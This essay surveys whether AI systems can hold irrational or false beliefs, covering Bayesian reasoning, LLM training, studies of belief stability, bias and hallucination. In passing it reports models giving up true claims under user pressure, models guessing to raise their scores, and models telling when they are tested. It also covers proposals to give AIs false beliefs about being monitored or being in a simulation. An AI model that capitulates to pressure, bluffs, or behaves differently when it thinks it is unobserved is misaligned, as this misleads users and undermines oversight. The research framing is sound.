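# Could an artificial intelligence be irrational, insane or self-deceived?

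## Beliefs, reasoning and training in a machine

Whether an artificial intelligence could be irrational, insane or self-deceived is largely a question about how a machine's beliefs relate to its abilities. The stock example is a system that is brilliant at physics and engineering, able to design an engine or work out the orbit of a comet, yet sincerely believes the Earth is flat and keeps believing it as it learns more. Humans do something like this fairly often. A competent engineer can believe a wild conspiracy theory for decades with no visible harm to their engineering. It is not obvious whether a machine could do the same.

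Some people hope that a machine deranged enough to want a catastrophe would be too confused to cause one. Others fear that a machine with one delusion but otherwise excellent judgement might act on that delusion very competently. A delusion here means a false belief that persists even though the holder has, and could use, evidence against it.

Some researchers would like to give AI systems false beliefs deliberately. In the talk *Deluding AIs*, Owain Evans (2025) discussed giving a system wrong information about making weapons, the belief that nobody monitors its reasoning, or a whole creed such as Catholicism. He also warned that a deluded system might behave unpredictably. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a "Simulation Theology" for machines. It is modelled on religious beliefs in inescapable monitoring and irreversible consequences, which the paper credits with restraining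 antisocial people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, have met colleagues with a similar hope. These colleagues would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat, so that it might never be sure it had reached the real world. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that this would work, partly because present systems can often tell when someone is testing them. Another page, *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, gives the more general reason that a truth like the roundness of the Earth shows up in too many other facts for a good reasoner to miss. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a brilliant flat-Earther is possible in principle.

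### What counts as belief in a machine

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, with or without conscious reflection, so a machine can print "the Earth is flat" without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sorts theories of belief into two main families. Representationalists hold that a believer has something in the head that stands for the fact and plays the right role there. The encyclopedia's example is an imaginary robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning "the chemical formula for water is H2O" and retrieves it whenever water comes up. For dispositionalists, such storage is incidental, and believing a claim means being disposed to assent to it, to be surprised if it turns out false, to accept what follows from it and to rely on it in plans. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) likewise identifies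 a link to action as the common feature, since believing a claim typically disposes one to act as if it were true.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of this idea is the one researchers most readily apply to machines. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. The predictor treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If the strategy yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, Dennett counts that system as a believer in the full sense. For example, one can predict that a chess computer will decline to take a knight because it "knows" that the capture would lose a rook. Dennett even applies the strategy, more modestly, to the thermostat.

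On this view, we credit a system by default with all the relevant truths that its experience has made available, so anyone who attributes a false belief to it must explain how that belief arose. Dennett tells of a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he heard that they are not. Perhaps he really believed that they were, but we would want to hear more before accepting this. A physicist's belief that the Earth is flat would need a much longer explanation, because so much of what a physicist does assumes a round planet.

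A workable definition of belief for machines combines elements of both families. On this definition, a belief is a stored or computed state that the system treats as true across many tasks, whether or not the system feels anything. A machine that recites flat-Earth doctrine but plots satellite orbits around a sphere therefore does not believe the doctrine.

### Evidence, belief and choice

The standard account of how a reasoner should revise a belief is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

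posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable the reasoner thinks one hypothesis is, compared with its rival, before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Suppose a reasoner starts at 100 to 1 in favour of a flat Earth, then watches ships disappear hull first over the horizon, which is ten times as probable if the Earth is round as if it is flat. The odds fall to 10 to 1. Two more independent observations of the same strength, perhaps of shadows and eclipses, bring the odds to 1 to 1 and then to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9% that the Earth is flat.

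An agent also needs a rule for choosing what to do. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest sum. If a bet wins *r* points when an event with probability *p* happens and loses one point otherwise, its expected utility is *pr* − (1 − *p*), so the bet is worth taking when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). At odds of two to one, *p* must be above a third.

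These rules correspond to two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is forming and revising beliefs as the evidence warrants. Instrumental rationality is choosing actions that serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. A captain who steers flawlessly by a wrong map that he had good reason to distrust fails only in the first way. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, point out that AI researchers mostly assess behaviour, because it is easier to observe than reasoning. Such assessments can miss a false belief as long as no task depends on it.

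### How a language model is made

The AI systems now at the centre of this question are language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Each is built around a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text from books, websites or computer code and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any kind of text.

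Accuracy about the world helps with this task only up to a point. The network has to continue an astronomy lecture as an astronomer would and a flat-Earth forum thread as the forum's members would, so training it to predict text produces a system that can voice many views. Developers narrow the range by finetuning, or further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check of mathematics or code. The model learns to agree with people if the raters like answers that agree with them.

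Recent models usually write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning text, before they answer. The model generates this text a token at a time, like any other text. Each new token depends on what the model has already written, so the chain works as scratch paper, and later steps can use earlier results. However, the chain does not necessarily record the real causes of the answer, because a model can write down reasons that played no part in its conclusion.

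### Whether language models hold beliefs steadily

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs stable enough for the flat-Earth question to arise. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models with a guessing game. A model received ten numbers, secretly picked one, and then answered yes-or-no questions from a second model trying to find it. After every turn, the experimenters copied the dialogue into a separate branch and asked the model there which number it had picked, so that its reply never entered the game. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed its pick on 43% of turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, changed its pick on every turn. When the game used named things instead of numbers, the rates fell to 23% and 12%, but the models still switched at least once in nearly every game of either kind.

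This is less damaging than it sounds, because a secret pick is not a belief about the world. The model had not written the pick down and computed each reply from the dialogue so far, so very little kept it fixed. Luo and colleagues report the drift for models that did not have the target in their text. By contrast, countless training texts bear on the shape of the Earth. The models are also old by the standards of the field.

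In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to get eight models available in October 2025, and eight successors from February 2026, to give up five commitments, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. The twenty-turn script mixed appeals to friendship with sceptical arguments about what a language model can know, and offered no evidence about the Earth. Every model gave up at least one commitment. In the October round, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o wrote "The Earth is flat," and GPT-4o described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Some of the February models resisted the friendship appeals and held out longer, but then yielded to the argument that their confidence merely reflects their training data.

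However, a model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood, or only suspended judgement, in even one of five runs. Sokol and colleagues don't claim that the models' inner beliefs changed, since a model that was merely accommodating the user could have produced the same words. The passage about the lamp-like sun doesn't show a change of belief either, because a novelist could write it without believing it. The experiment does show that a model's statements can change under pressure, so a single conversation is poor evidence of what the model believes.

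In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) in effect quantified Dennett's test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the hidden werewolf, and which way the result of a social-science experiment went. Each model answered sixteen prompts about every case. Some asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, for instance by offering a bet or by setting penalties for a miss and a false alarm. They matched the numbers so that a maximiser of expected utility would switch from no to yes at the same probability in each version. For the two-to-one bet, that probability is the one third derived above.

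Smolin and Wilder then used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the remaining answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, many of which shifted their threshold when only the wording changed. Ren and colleagues (2025) had seen a similar trend in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie, in which larger models passed checks on the consistency of their beliefs more often.

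So the doubt about stable beliefs is weakest for the most capable systems, where the flat-Earth question also matters most. But a set of answers can be consistent with each other and still rest on a falsehood. Smolin and Wilder also tested only one-off decisions, so their work doesn't show how well a belief lasts through a long task.

They also started five separate chains of thought on the same case and then asked the model for probabilities. About half of the variation in the replies depended on which chain the model was continuing. So two copies of a model with identical weights can reason their way to different beliefs. A false belief might be stored in the weights and appear in every conversation, or it might form during one long run and disappear when the run ends.

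Behaviour is not the only evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that researchers have less behaviour to go on with a language model but far more access to its insides. A common instrument is the probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity and estimates whether the model treats a statement as true. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to ask how well a belief stands up beside a model's other beliefs. They define the stability of a believed claim *P* as

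γ(*P*) = the share of other claims *x*, among those the model does not reject, for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*

Here Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*, and *t* is the lowest probability at which the model still counts as believing something. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief that Oslo is in Norway is more fragile. Across twelve models, beliefs about city locations were typically more stable (0.88) than beliefs about medical treatments (0.71). When a user challenged beliefs that a model held equally strongly, the less stable ones changed more in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. The measure depends on the quality of the probes, but it makes precise the idea that a belief can have more or less support from the beliefs around it.

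Language models may not always revise those beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. A Bayesian reasoner should not be able to predict which way its opinion will move, because if it expected to become more confident, it should be more confident already. *From Drift to Coherence* describes a test of this condition in which a model repeatedly answers the same multiple-choice question. The model's probabilities drifted in the early rounds, so it was not behaving as a strict Bayesian at that stage.

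### Designed systems and trained ones

Many of the arguments about irrational machines are older than language models, and the people who first made them were thinking of a different machine, which Yudkowsky named "seed AI". LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, defines it in *Seed AI* as a general intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code, with no human intervention. Its designers would choose its initial faculties, but it could later read its own workings and change anything it judged inadequate.

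A language model's developers write the training procedure and choose the data, but they don't design its beliefs directly. The beliefs form in the weights, where no single number represents, for example, the shape of the Earth. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, a system that learns from data picks up human biases from the data, whereas problems in a rule-based system come from the rules that people wrote.

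Several of the early arguments depend on the older picture. A machine that has only the faculties its designers gave it will lack self-deception unless somebody builds it in. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who deceive themselves, so it is much less reassuring that no designer chose to include self-deception. The claim that a capable system would find and repair its own irrationality is also more plausible for a program that can read its source code than for a network of unlabelled numbers. A trained system might still help to improve its successor by writing training data or finding faults in the training code. That is slower and less direct than the self-repair described in the early arguments, and it depends on the system noticing that something is wrong.

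## What "irrational" should mean for a machine

We need to know what counts as irrational before asking whether a system would repair its own irrationality. People use the word for at least five different faults, some of which are not failures of reasoning.

### Five faults that share a name

Errors that come from ignorance are the most innocent, because the reasoning can be acceptable even when a relevant fact is missing. A child who has never heard that whales are mammals may call a whale a fish, and a language model whose training data stopped before an election may name the previous president when asked who is president.

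A random slip is an error with no particular direction. Someone adding up a restaurant bill might drop a digit, then get the right total on the second try. Language models also make random slips. They normally pick each token partly by chance, so a model that gets a sum right nine times may get it wrong the tenth.

A systematic bias pushes errors in the same direction. People who see an arbitrary high number before estimating a price tend to estimate too high, which psychologists call anchoring. A model may similarly favour whichever option comes first in a list.

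Some errors come from sensible shortcuts. A doctor in an emergency treats the most likely illness before the test results arrive, and will occasionally be wrong. A chess program looks only a limited number of moves ahead because its time is limited, so it can miss a win that a deeper search would have found.

Finally, a reasoner may have the evidence and fail to use it. A gambler might keep careful records of his losses and still believe he is ahead. Similarly, a coding agent might read a log showing that its test failed and carry on as if the test had passed. A delusion is a lasting failure of this kind.

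An experimenter can often tell these faults apart by what removes them. Supplying the missing information removes ignorance, and more time should reduce errors caused by shortcuts. Asking the same question many times averages out random slips but not a bias. Repeating the evidence will not much help a reasoner that already ignores it. The brilliant physicist who thinks the Earth is flat has this last fault, since a physicist already knows enough to refute the belief.

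### Four standards, and a case where they conflict

There are also rival standards of rationality. The first is whether the reasoner's beliefs are consistent. For probabilities, the usual test is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely and a dry day 50% likely. It should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs £1.10 and wins exactly £1, so the agent loses 10p whatever the weather. An agent is open to such bets exactly when its probabilities break the basic laws of probability.

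Calibration measures how closely a reasoner's confidence matches how often it is right. A reasoner is well calibrated if 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence turn out to be true, and likewise at every other level. This standard can be easy to meet. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

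The standard for instrumental rationality is success in achieving goals. Someone has to specify those goals, and the standard has to allow for luck, so theorists usually judge an action by its expected utility rather than its actual outcome.

The fourth standard, bounded optimality, takes the cost of thinking into account. A program that would find the perfect chess move after a million years is useless in a game. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian therefore assess whole programs instead of single decisions:

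bounded-optimal program = the program *l*, among those that machine *M* can run, with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*, *U*)

Here *V* is the expected utility, measured by the utility function *U*, of running the program *l* on the machine *M* in the environment *E*. A bounded-optimal program for a slow machine may make moves that look foolish to someone with a faster one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi consider bounded optimality arguably the best framework for AI, but accept that it is often hard to achieve in practice. It is also hard to check, because nobody knows what the best possible program for a data centre would be. Russell and Subramanian offer a weaker version, which requires only that a program match the best one when the program is given a machine faster by some constant factor.

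The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to people under the name "resource-rational analysis". They assume that the mind makes nearly the best use of its limited computing power, work out which shortcut would then be best, and compare it with what people do. On this account, even anchoring can be sensible. A person starts from the number at hand and adjusts it in small steps until the next step is no longer worth the effort, so the estimate ends up a little too close to the anchor.

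One worry is that a researcher who is free to choose how much time and mistakes matter could excuse almost any error this way. But the account can be tested, because it predicts that people with more time, or more to lose from a mistake, will end up further from the anchor.

The same machine can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column below adds a score that counts one point for each right answer and minus one for each wrong answer.

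| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

If the goal is to get as many questions right as possible, o4-mini is the better agent. But only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, compared with nearly half for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so anyone who took its answers at face value would be misled most of the time. With a penalty for errors, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores much higher, although a model that refused every question would have beaten both. Asking which model is more rational makes little sense without specifying the standard.

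### The mammogram problem

Sometimes every standard supports the same answer. Suppose 1% of the women at a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

The odds of cancer before the test are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as probable with cancer as without it (90% against 9%), so the odds after a positive test are 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the 98 women with positive results have cancer.

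Gigerenzer (2011) reports putting this question to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session on risk. Sixty percent believed the answer was between 80 and 90%, and another 19% believed it was 1%. The first group had probably confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. So most of these doctors neglected the base rate, but about a fifth made the opposite mistake, answering as if a positive test did not change the chance of cancer.

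The question supplies every number needed to answer it, so none of this was ignorance. People do better when such problems use counts of people instead of probabilities, but most still get the answer wrong. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies, which found success rates of about 24% with counts and 4% with probabilities.

A current language model may well answer 9%, but this is weak evidence of good reasoning because the problem appears in so many textbooks. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tried to get round this by testing eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on 50 standard probability exercises and 20 counterintuitive ones. Each model answered every problem four times with a chain of thought and four times without. The average score was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59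 on the counterintuitive ones, where ChatGPT 5.4 with a chain of thought did best at 0.84. The models were nearly perfect on most of the famous paradoxes in their original form, but scores fell by more than 20% on average when Avena and colleagues disguised the same problems in a new story.

One of their problems alters the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to win a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the new version, the doors hide two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens a door at random from the unchosen ones that hide a sheep, and it happens to reveal the ordinary sheep. If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If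 it hides the car, the host had only an even chance of doing so. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the contestant has already picked the special sheep, so the contestant should stay.

Several models recommended switching. They seem to have recognised the puzzle and reproduced its famous answer. A person who had memorised that answer might make the same mistake, which is a failure to use evidence, since the changed rules were in the question.

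The models were also easy to mislead. When the prompt included another model's plausible but wrong solution, average scores fell by 34% relative to the original results, and using a chain of thought did not clearly help.

### Whether models make human mistakes

Earlier tests suggested that language models are irrational differently from people. In 2024, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave models classic tests of human bias. According to Avena and colleagues, many of the errors in those tests were not the ones people make. Some models miscalculated, and others reasoned correctly but then gave a wrong answer.

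Later studies are much larger. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers 45 models and eight biases, using 220 scenarios written by psychologists and more than 2.8 million responses. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reports that the models followed the human bias in 18 to 57% of cases. That figure does not show whether the models were unbiased in the other cases or leaned the other way.

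Kraishan's own experiment separates these possibilities. It used 30 short stories about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each story had a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature that sways people, such as a stray number. Seven models from four developers chose an answer on a scale of seven or eleven options, ten times for each version, so random slips largely averaged out. The bias score was

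*s* = *k* × (mean answer with the feature − mean answer without it) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of options and *k* is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction.

All seven models showed human-like anchoring, with an average score of +0.16, or about one step on a seven-point scale. On framing, people tend to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses than when the same choice is described in terms of gains, but the models shifted the opposite way, by an average of 0.34. They were as inconsistent as a person who falls for the framing, but someone checking only for the human bias would have missed it.

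Every model also tended towards the opposite of three other biases (loss aversion, confirmation bias and the sunk-cost fallacy), although five stories are too few to establish a reversal. Kraishan suggests that the loss-aversion result is what one would expect from a system that simply maximises expected value, in which case an economist might not call it a fault.

Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than versions that answered at once. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, showed no less overall bias when it reasoned for an average of about 600 tokens than when it didn't reason at all. If anchoring were a sensible shortcut for saving effort, a reasoner should move away from the anchor when it has more room to think, and these models didn't. Their anchoring looks more like a habit picked up in training. None of them reasoned at great length, though, so the result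 may not hold for much longer chains of thought.

Reasoning does seem to help when there is something to calculate. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on a review site. They asked related questions both in separate chats and within a single chat. They also had models identify proteins from a series of measurements in invented worlds, where the proteins were fictional so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The models generally violated Bayes' rule without a chain of thought. When they used one, they mostly obeyed the laws of probability within a single chat. They also computed the exact probabilities in the simpler protein worlds, and came close in the harder ones when they could run code.

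The two results are compatible. A model can use a chain of thought to check its answer to a probability problem, but when it has to make a judgement about a manager's budget in a story, it has no way to find out whether a stray number has influenced that judgement.

Models can also be inconsistent in how they judge people. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet problems that require base rates. Both models did about as well as humans. They then judged a hypothetical person who had reasoned the same way, and condemned that person more harshly than human participants did. Newer models may behave differently.

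The sources of these errors help explain why some resemble human errors and others don't. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists three: human errors in the training text, features of the network that make word order matter too much, and training on the ratings of people who have biases of their own. The first and third would tend to reproduce human mistakes, but the second has no obvious human counterpart. Even where the behaviour matches, the cause may differ, so *CogBias* (2026), another set of tests, uses "cognitive bias" only for patterns of behaviour that resemble human ones and makes no claim about the process behind them.

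### Why models make things up

The best-known fault of language models is that they state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model that believed a false date would presumably have repeated it, so this one probably had no belief about the birthday and made up a date each time.

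Some of these errors would arise even from flawless training data. Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn, whereas birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues treat a language model as if it were sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and prove that, roughly,

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the rate of false output should also be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

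The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the text it learned from. Such a model has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it produces one. A model could avoid all falsehoods by always replying "I don't know", but its probabilities would then match the text poorly. Calibration therefore conflicts with avoiding falsehoods at this stage.

According to Kalai and colleagues, later training doesn't fully correct the problem because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and an admission of ignorance has none, so guessing is always the better policy. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this kind of marking. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question.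 If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

On the scoring account, a model that hallucinates resembles a student who bluffs in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Bluffing is rational for the student because it can raise the score, and the mistake belongs to whoever set the exam. The comparison doesn't require the model to want points, because developers keep the versions that score well, and those tend to be the ones that guess.

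However, the exam is only part of the problem. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them the marking scheme. The models declined more questions when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher, but not nearly enough. When the penalty was equivalent to three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so by the standard they had been given, they would have done better to answer nothing.

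They also had evidence that could have helped. Kalai and colleagues asked each model the same question twice and recorded no answer if the replies disagreed. In the version without a stated marking scheme, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. But with one point deducted per error, it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. A model that has such a signal and still answers confidently is failing to use evidence it has, even if it learned to do so from the exam.

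Hallucination may also come from training on human ratings, which can reward a confident error if the rater shares it. There is also a formal proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that any system can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. For example, a database of answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it returned "I don't know" for every other question.

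### Is the irrationality only in the observer's eyes?

The computer scientist Robert Marks would probably say that the question of blame is easy to answer. In the Mind Matters interview *So, Can a Computer Really Be Irrational?*, he accepts that an AI can be irrational, but only "from the point of an observer". His example is Oko, a Soviet early-warning system that reported sunlight reflected off clouds as American missiles. The officer on duty reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than one or two missiles, and the Soviets did not retaliate.

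Marks seems right about Oko. The system's fault was that it had no information about American strategy. No part of it conflicted with another, and we call its alarm irrational only by comparison with what the officer knew.

Other tests compare a machine with itself. Filbry and colleagues build their Dutch books from the model's own probabilities, and Kraishan compares a model's answers to two versions of one story. An observer still has to interpret the outputs as probabilities or choices, as we do with people. After that, whether they are consistent doesn't depend on the observer. For example, if a model gives a claim a probability of 60% and its negation 50%, the two don't add up to 100%.

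Marks's view is stronger when applied to goals. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models look irrational because people judge them by measures that differ from their training goals. A network that continues a flat-Earth thread with more flat-Earth claims has succeeded at predicting text. But this objection is weaker when the task states the goal. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses problems whose descriptions determine both the right belief and the best action, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess what the model was trying to do. The marking schemes that Kalai and colleagues announced also largely remove this guesswork for factual questions.

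### Could a mostly irrational machine have beliefs at all?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued for a different limit on irrationality. To work out what a speaker of an unknown language means, you need to know what she believes, but to find out what she believes, you need to know what her sentences mean. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that she is mostly right about her surroundings and mostly consistent, and then see which meanings fit.

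He thought this was more than politeness. In his view, a belief is about a particular thing only because of its place among many other beliefs. If most of those were false or contradicted one another, nothing would determine what any of them was about. On this view, a creature could not be mostly irrational, because it would then have no beliefs.

In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson applied this to the belief that the Earth is flat. He asked whether we can be sure that some of the ancients believed this, given how few of our other beliefs about the Earth they shared. If someone has no idea that it is a large, solid body going round a star, are they really thinking about the Earth?

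Davidson's argument leaves room for some irrational beliefs. A physicist with one wild belief and thousands of sound ones easily passes his test, and so would a machine like that. The systems that might fail are those whose answers change with every rewording of a question. On Davidson's view, such a system hardly has beliefs at all, so it isn't deranged.

Several philosophers think that even this asks for too much rationality. Richard Grandy proposed that we should credit others with the beliefs we would have in their position, including the mistakes. Suppose a guest at a party sees a man drinking water from a martini glass and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man he sees is not a philosopher, but a philosopher really is drinking a martini in the garden, out of sight. On a charitable interpretation, the remark is about the man in the garden, since that makes it true,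 but it is much more sensible to credit the guest with an understandable error. Grandy's advice is harder to follow with a language model, because it is difficult to imagine being in its position. Few people would have predicted the reversed framing effect by asking what they would do themselves.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argued that no finite mind could be fully consistent. A hundred independent statements can be true or false in about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to check. He concluded that a believer must draw some, but nowhere near all, of the sound inferences available to it. This standard suits language models well because they can pass Dutch-book tests within one chat and still give incompatible answers in two separate ones.

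Stephen Stich went further in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He held that we attribute beliefs to a mind by comparing it with our own, so we can't do this when the mind is too unlike ours. On his view, that is a limit of our vocabulary, and we can infer little from it about what the mind can do. A machine too strange for anyone to credit with beliefs might still have internal states that guide its actions, and those states could misrepresent the world.

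## How a consistent reasoner can stay wrong

A reasoner can have perfectly consistent beliefs, revise them exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and still be wrong forever. It may start too far from the truth, have an explanation for any possible evidence, or never look for evidence that would correct it. A machine stuck in one of these ways would pass every Dutch-book test, so it would be hard to blame its false belief on bad reasoning.

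### Starting too far from the truth

Suppose a reasoner starts with odds of a trillion to one that the Earth is flat. It then makes twelve independent observations, each ten times as probable if the Earth is round as if it is flat. Each observation divides the odds by ten, so after twelve the odds are even. After twelve more, the odds are a trillion to one that the Earth is round. A very strong prior therefore only delays the correction, as long as the reasoner keeps getting good evidence.

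Weak evidence takes much longer. If each observation were only 1% more probable on a round Earth, the reasoner would need about 2,800 of them to reach even odds. The observations also have to be independent. If the reasoner doubts the camera, twelve photographs from it are little better evidence than one.

No amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A reasoner that assigns zero probability to a round Earth will still do so after a million observations.

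A prior also determines which way the evidence points. According to *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, on some priors everything you have seen strongly indicates that John McCain beat Barack Obama in the 2008 US election. For example, someone might start out nearly certain that newspapers always name the loser as the winner. For that person, every headline about Obama's victory is evidence that McCain won. This person updates correctly, so the mistake must be in the prior. Rational priors should presumably favour reliable senses, simple theories and a world in which unobserved things resemble observed ones, but it is hard to say what justifies these preferences.

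Yudkowsky has imagined minds that expect the future to differ from the past. The more often something has happened, the less they expect it to happen again. They would keep using this prior even if it had never worked, because they would take its past failures as a reason to expect it to work next time.

Reasoning of this kind is sometimes correct. Suppose you draw nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If every draw has the same unknown chance of being red, and you began with no idea what that chance was, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. But if you know the urn started with ten balls of each colour, and you are not putting them back, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. In this case, each white ball you draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

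Applied to everything, however, the habit is disastrous. After *n* sunrises in *n* days, the two kinds of mind would give these probabilities for another:

ordinary mind: (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

anti-inductive mind: 1/(*n* + 2)

After nine sunrises, the ordinary mind is about 91% confident of a tenth and the anti-inductive mind about 9%. Both are consistent, so nobody could make a Dutch book against either. But the ordinary rule gave those nine sunrises a probability of one in ten, while the anti-inductive rule gave them about one in 3.6 million. Even a mind that began with odds of a trillion to one in favour of the anti-inductive rule would prefer the ordinary one after fifteen sunrises, so a mind can stay anti-inductive for long only if it gives the ordinary rule almost no chance at the start.

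It is hard to see how such a mind could function, because to carry out any plan it has to rely on its memory and tools working as they did a moment ago. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains like this.

Some of Yudkowsky's imagined minds reject Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. *What is an anti-Occamian prior* argues that no prior can favour complicated theories without limit. If one theory has a probability of 0.01%, at most 9,999 others can be as probable, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive theories cannot total more than 100%. Since there are infinitely many theories, all those beyond some level of complexity must be less probable than that one. However, a prior could meet this condition and still rank the truth behind ten billion more complicated theories. The limit also does not apply to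 a mind that considers only a finite number of theories.

An anti-inductive prior seems much less disabling when it covers only one subject. A gambler who thinks red is due after a run of black still expects his car to start as usual when he leaves the casino.

### Explaining the evidence away

Someone can also keep a false belief by supposing that the evidence against it is staged. If the staging hypothesis predicts every observation exactly as well as the truth does, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so their relative odds never change.

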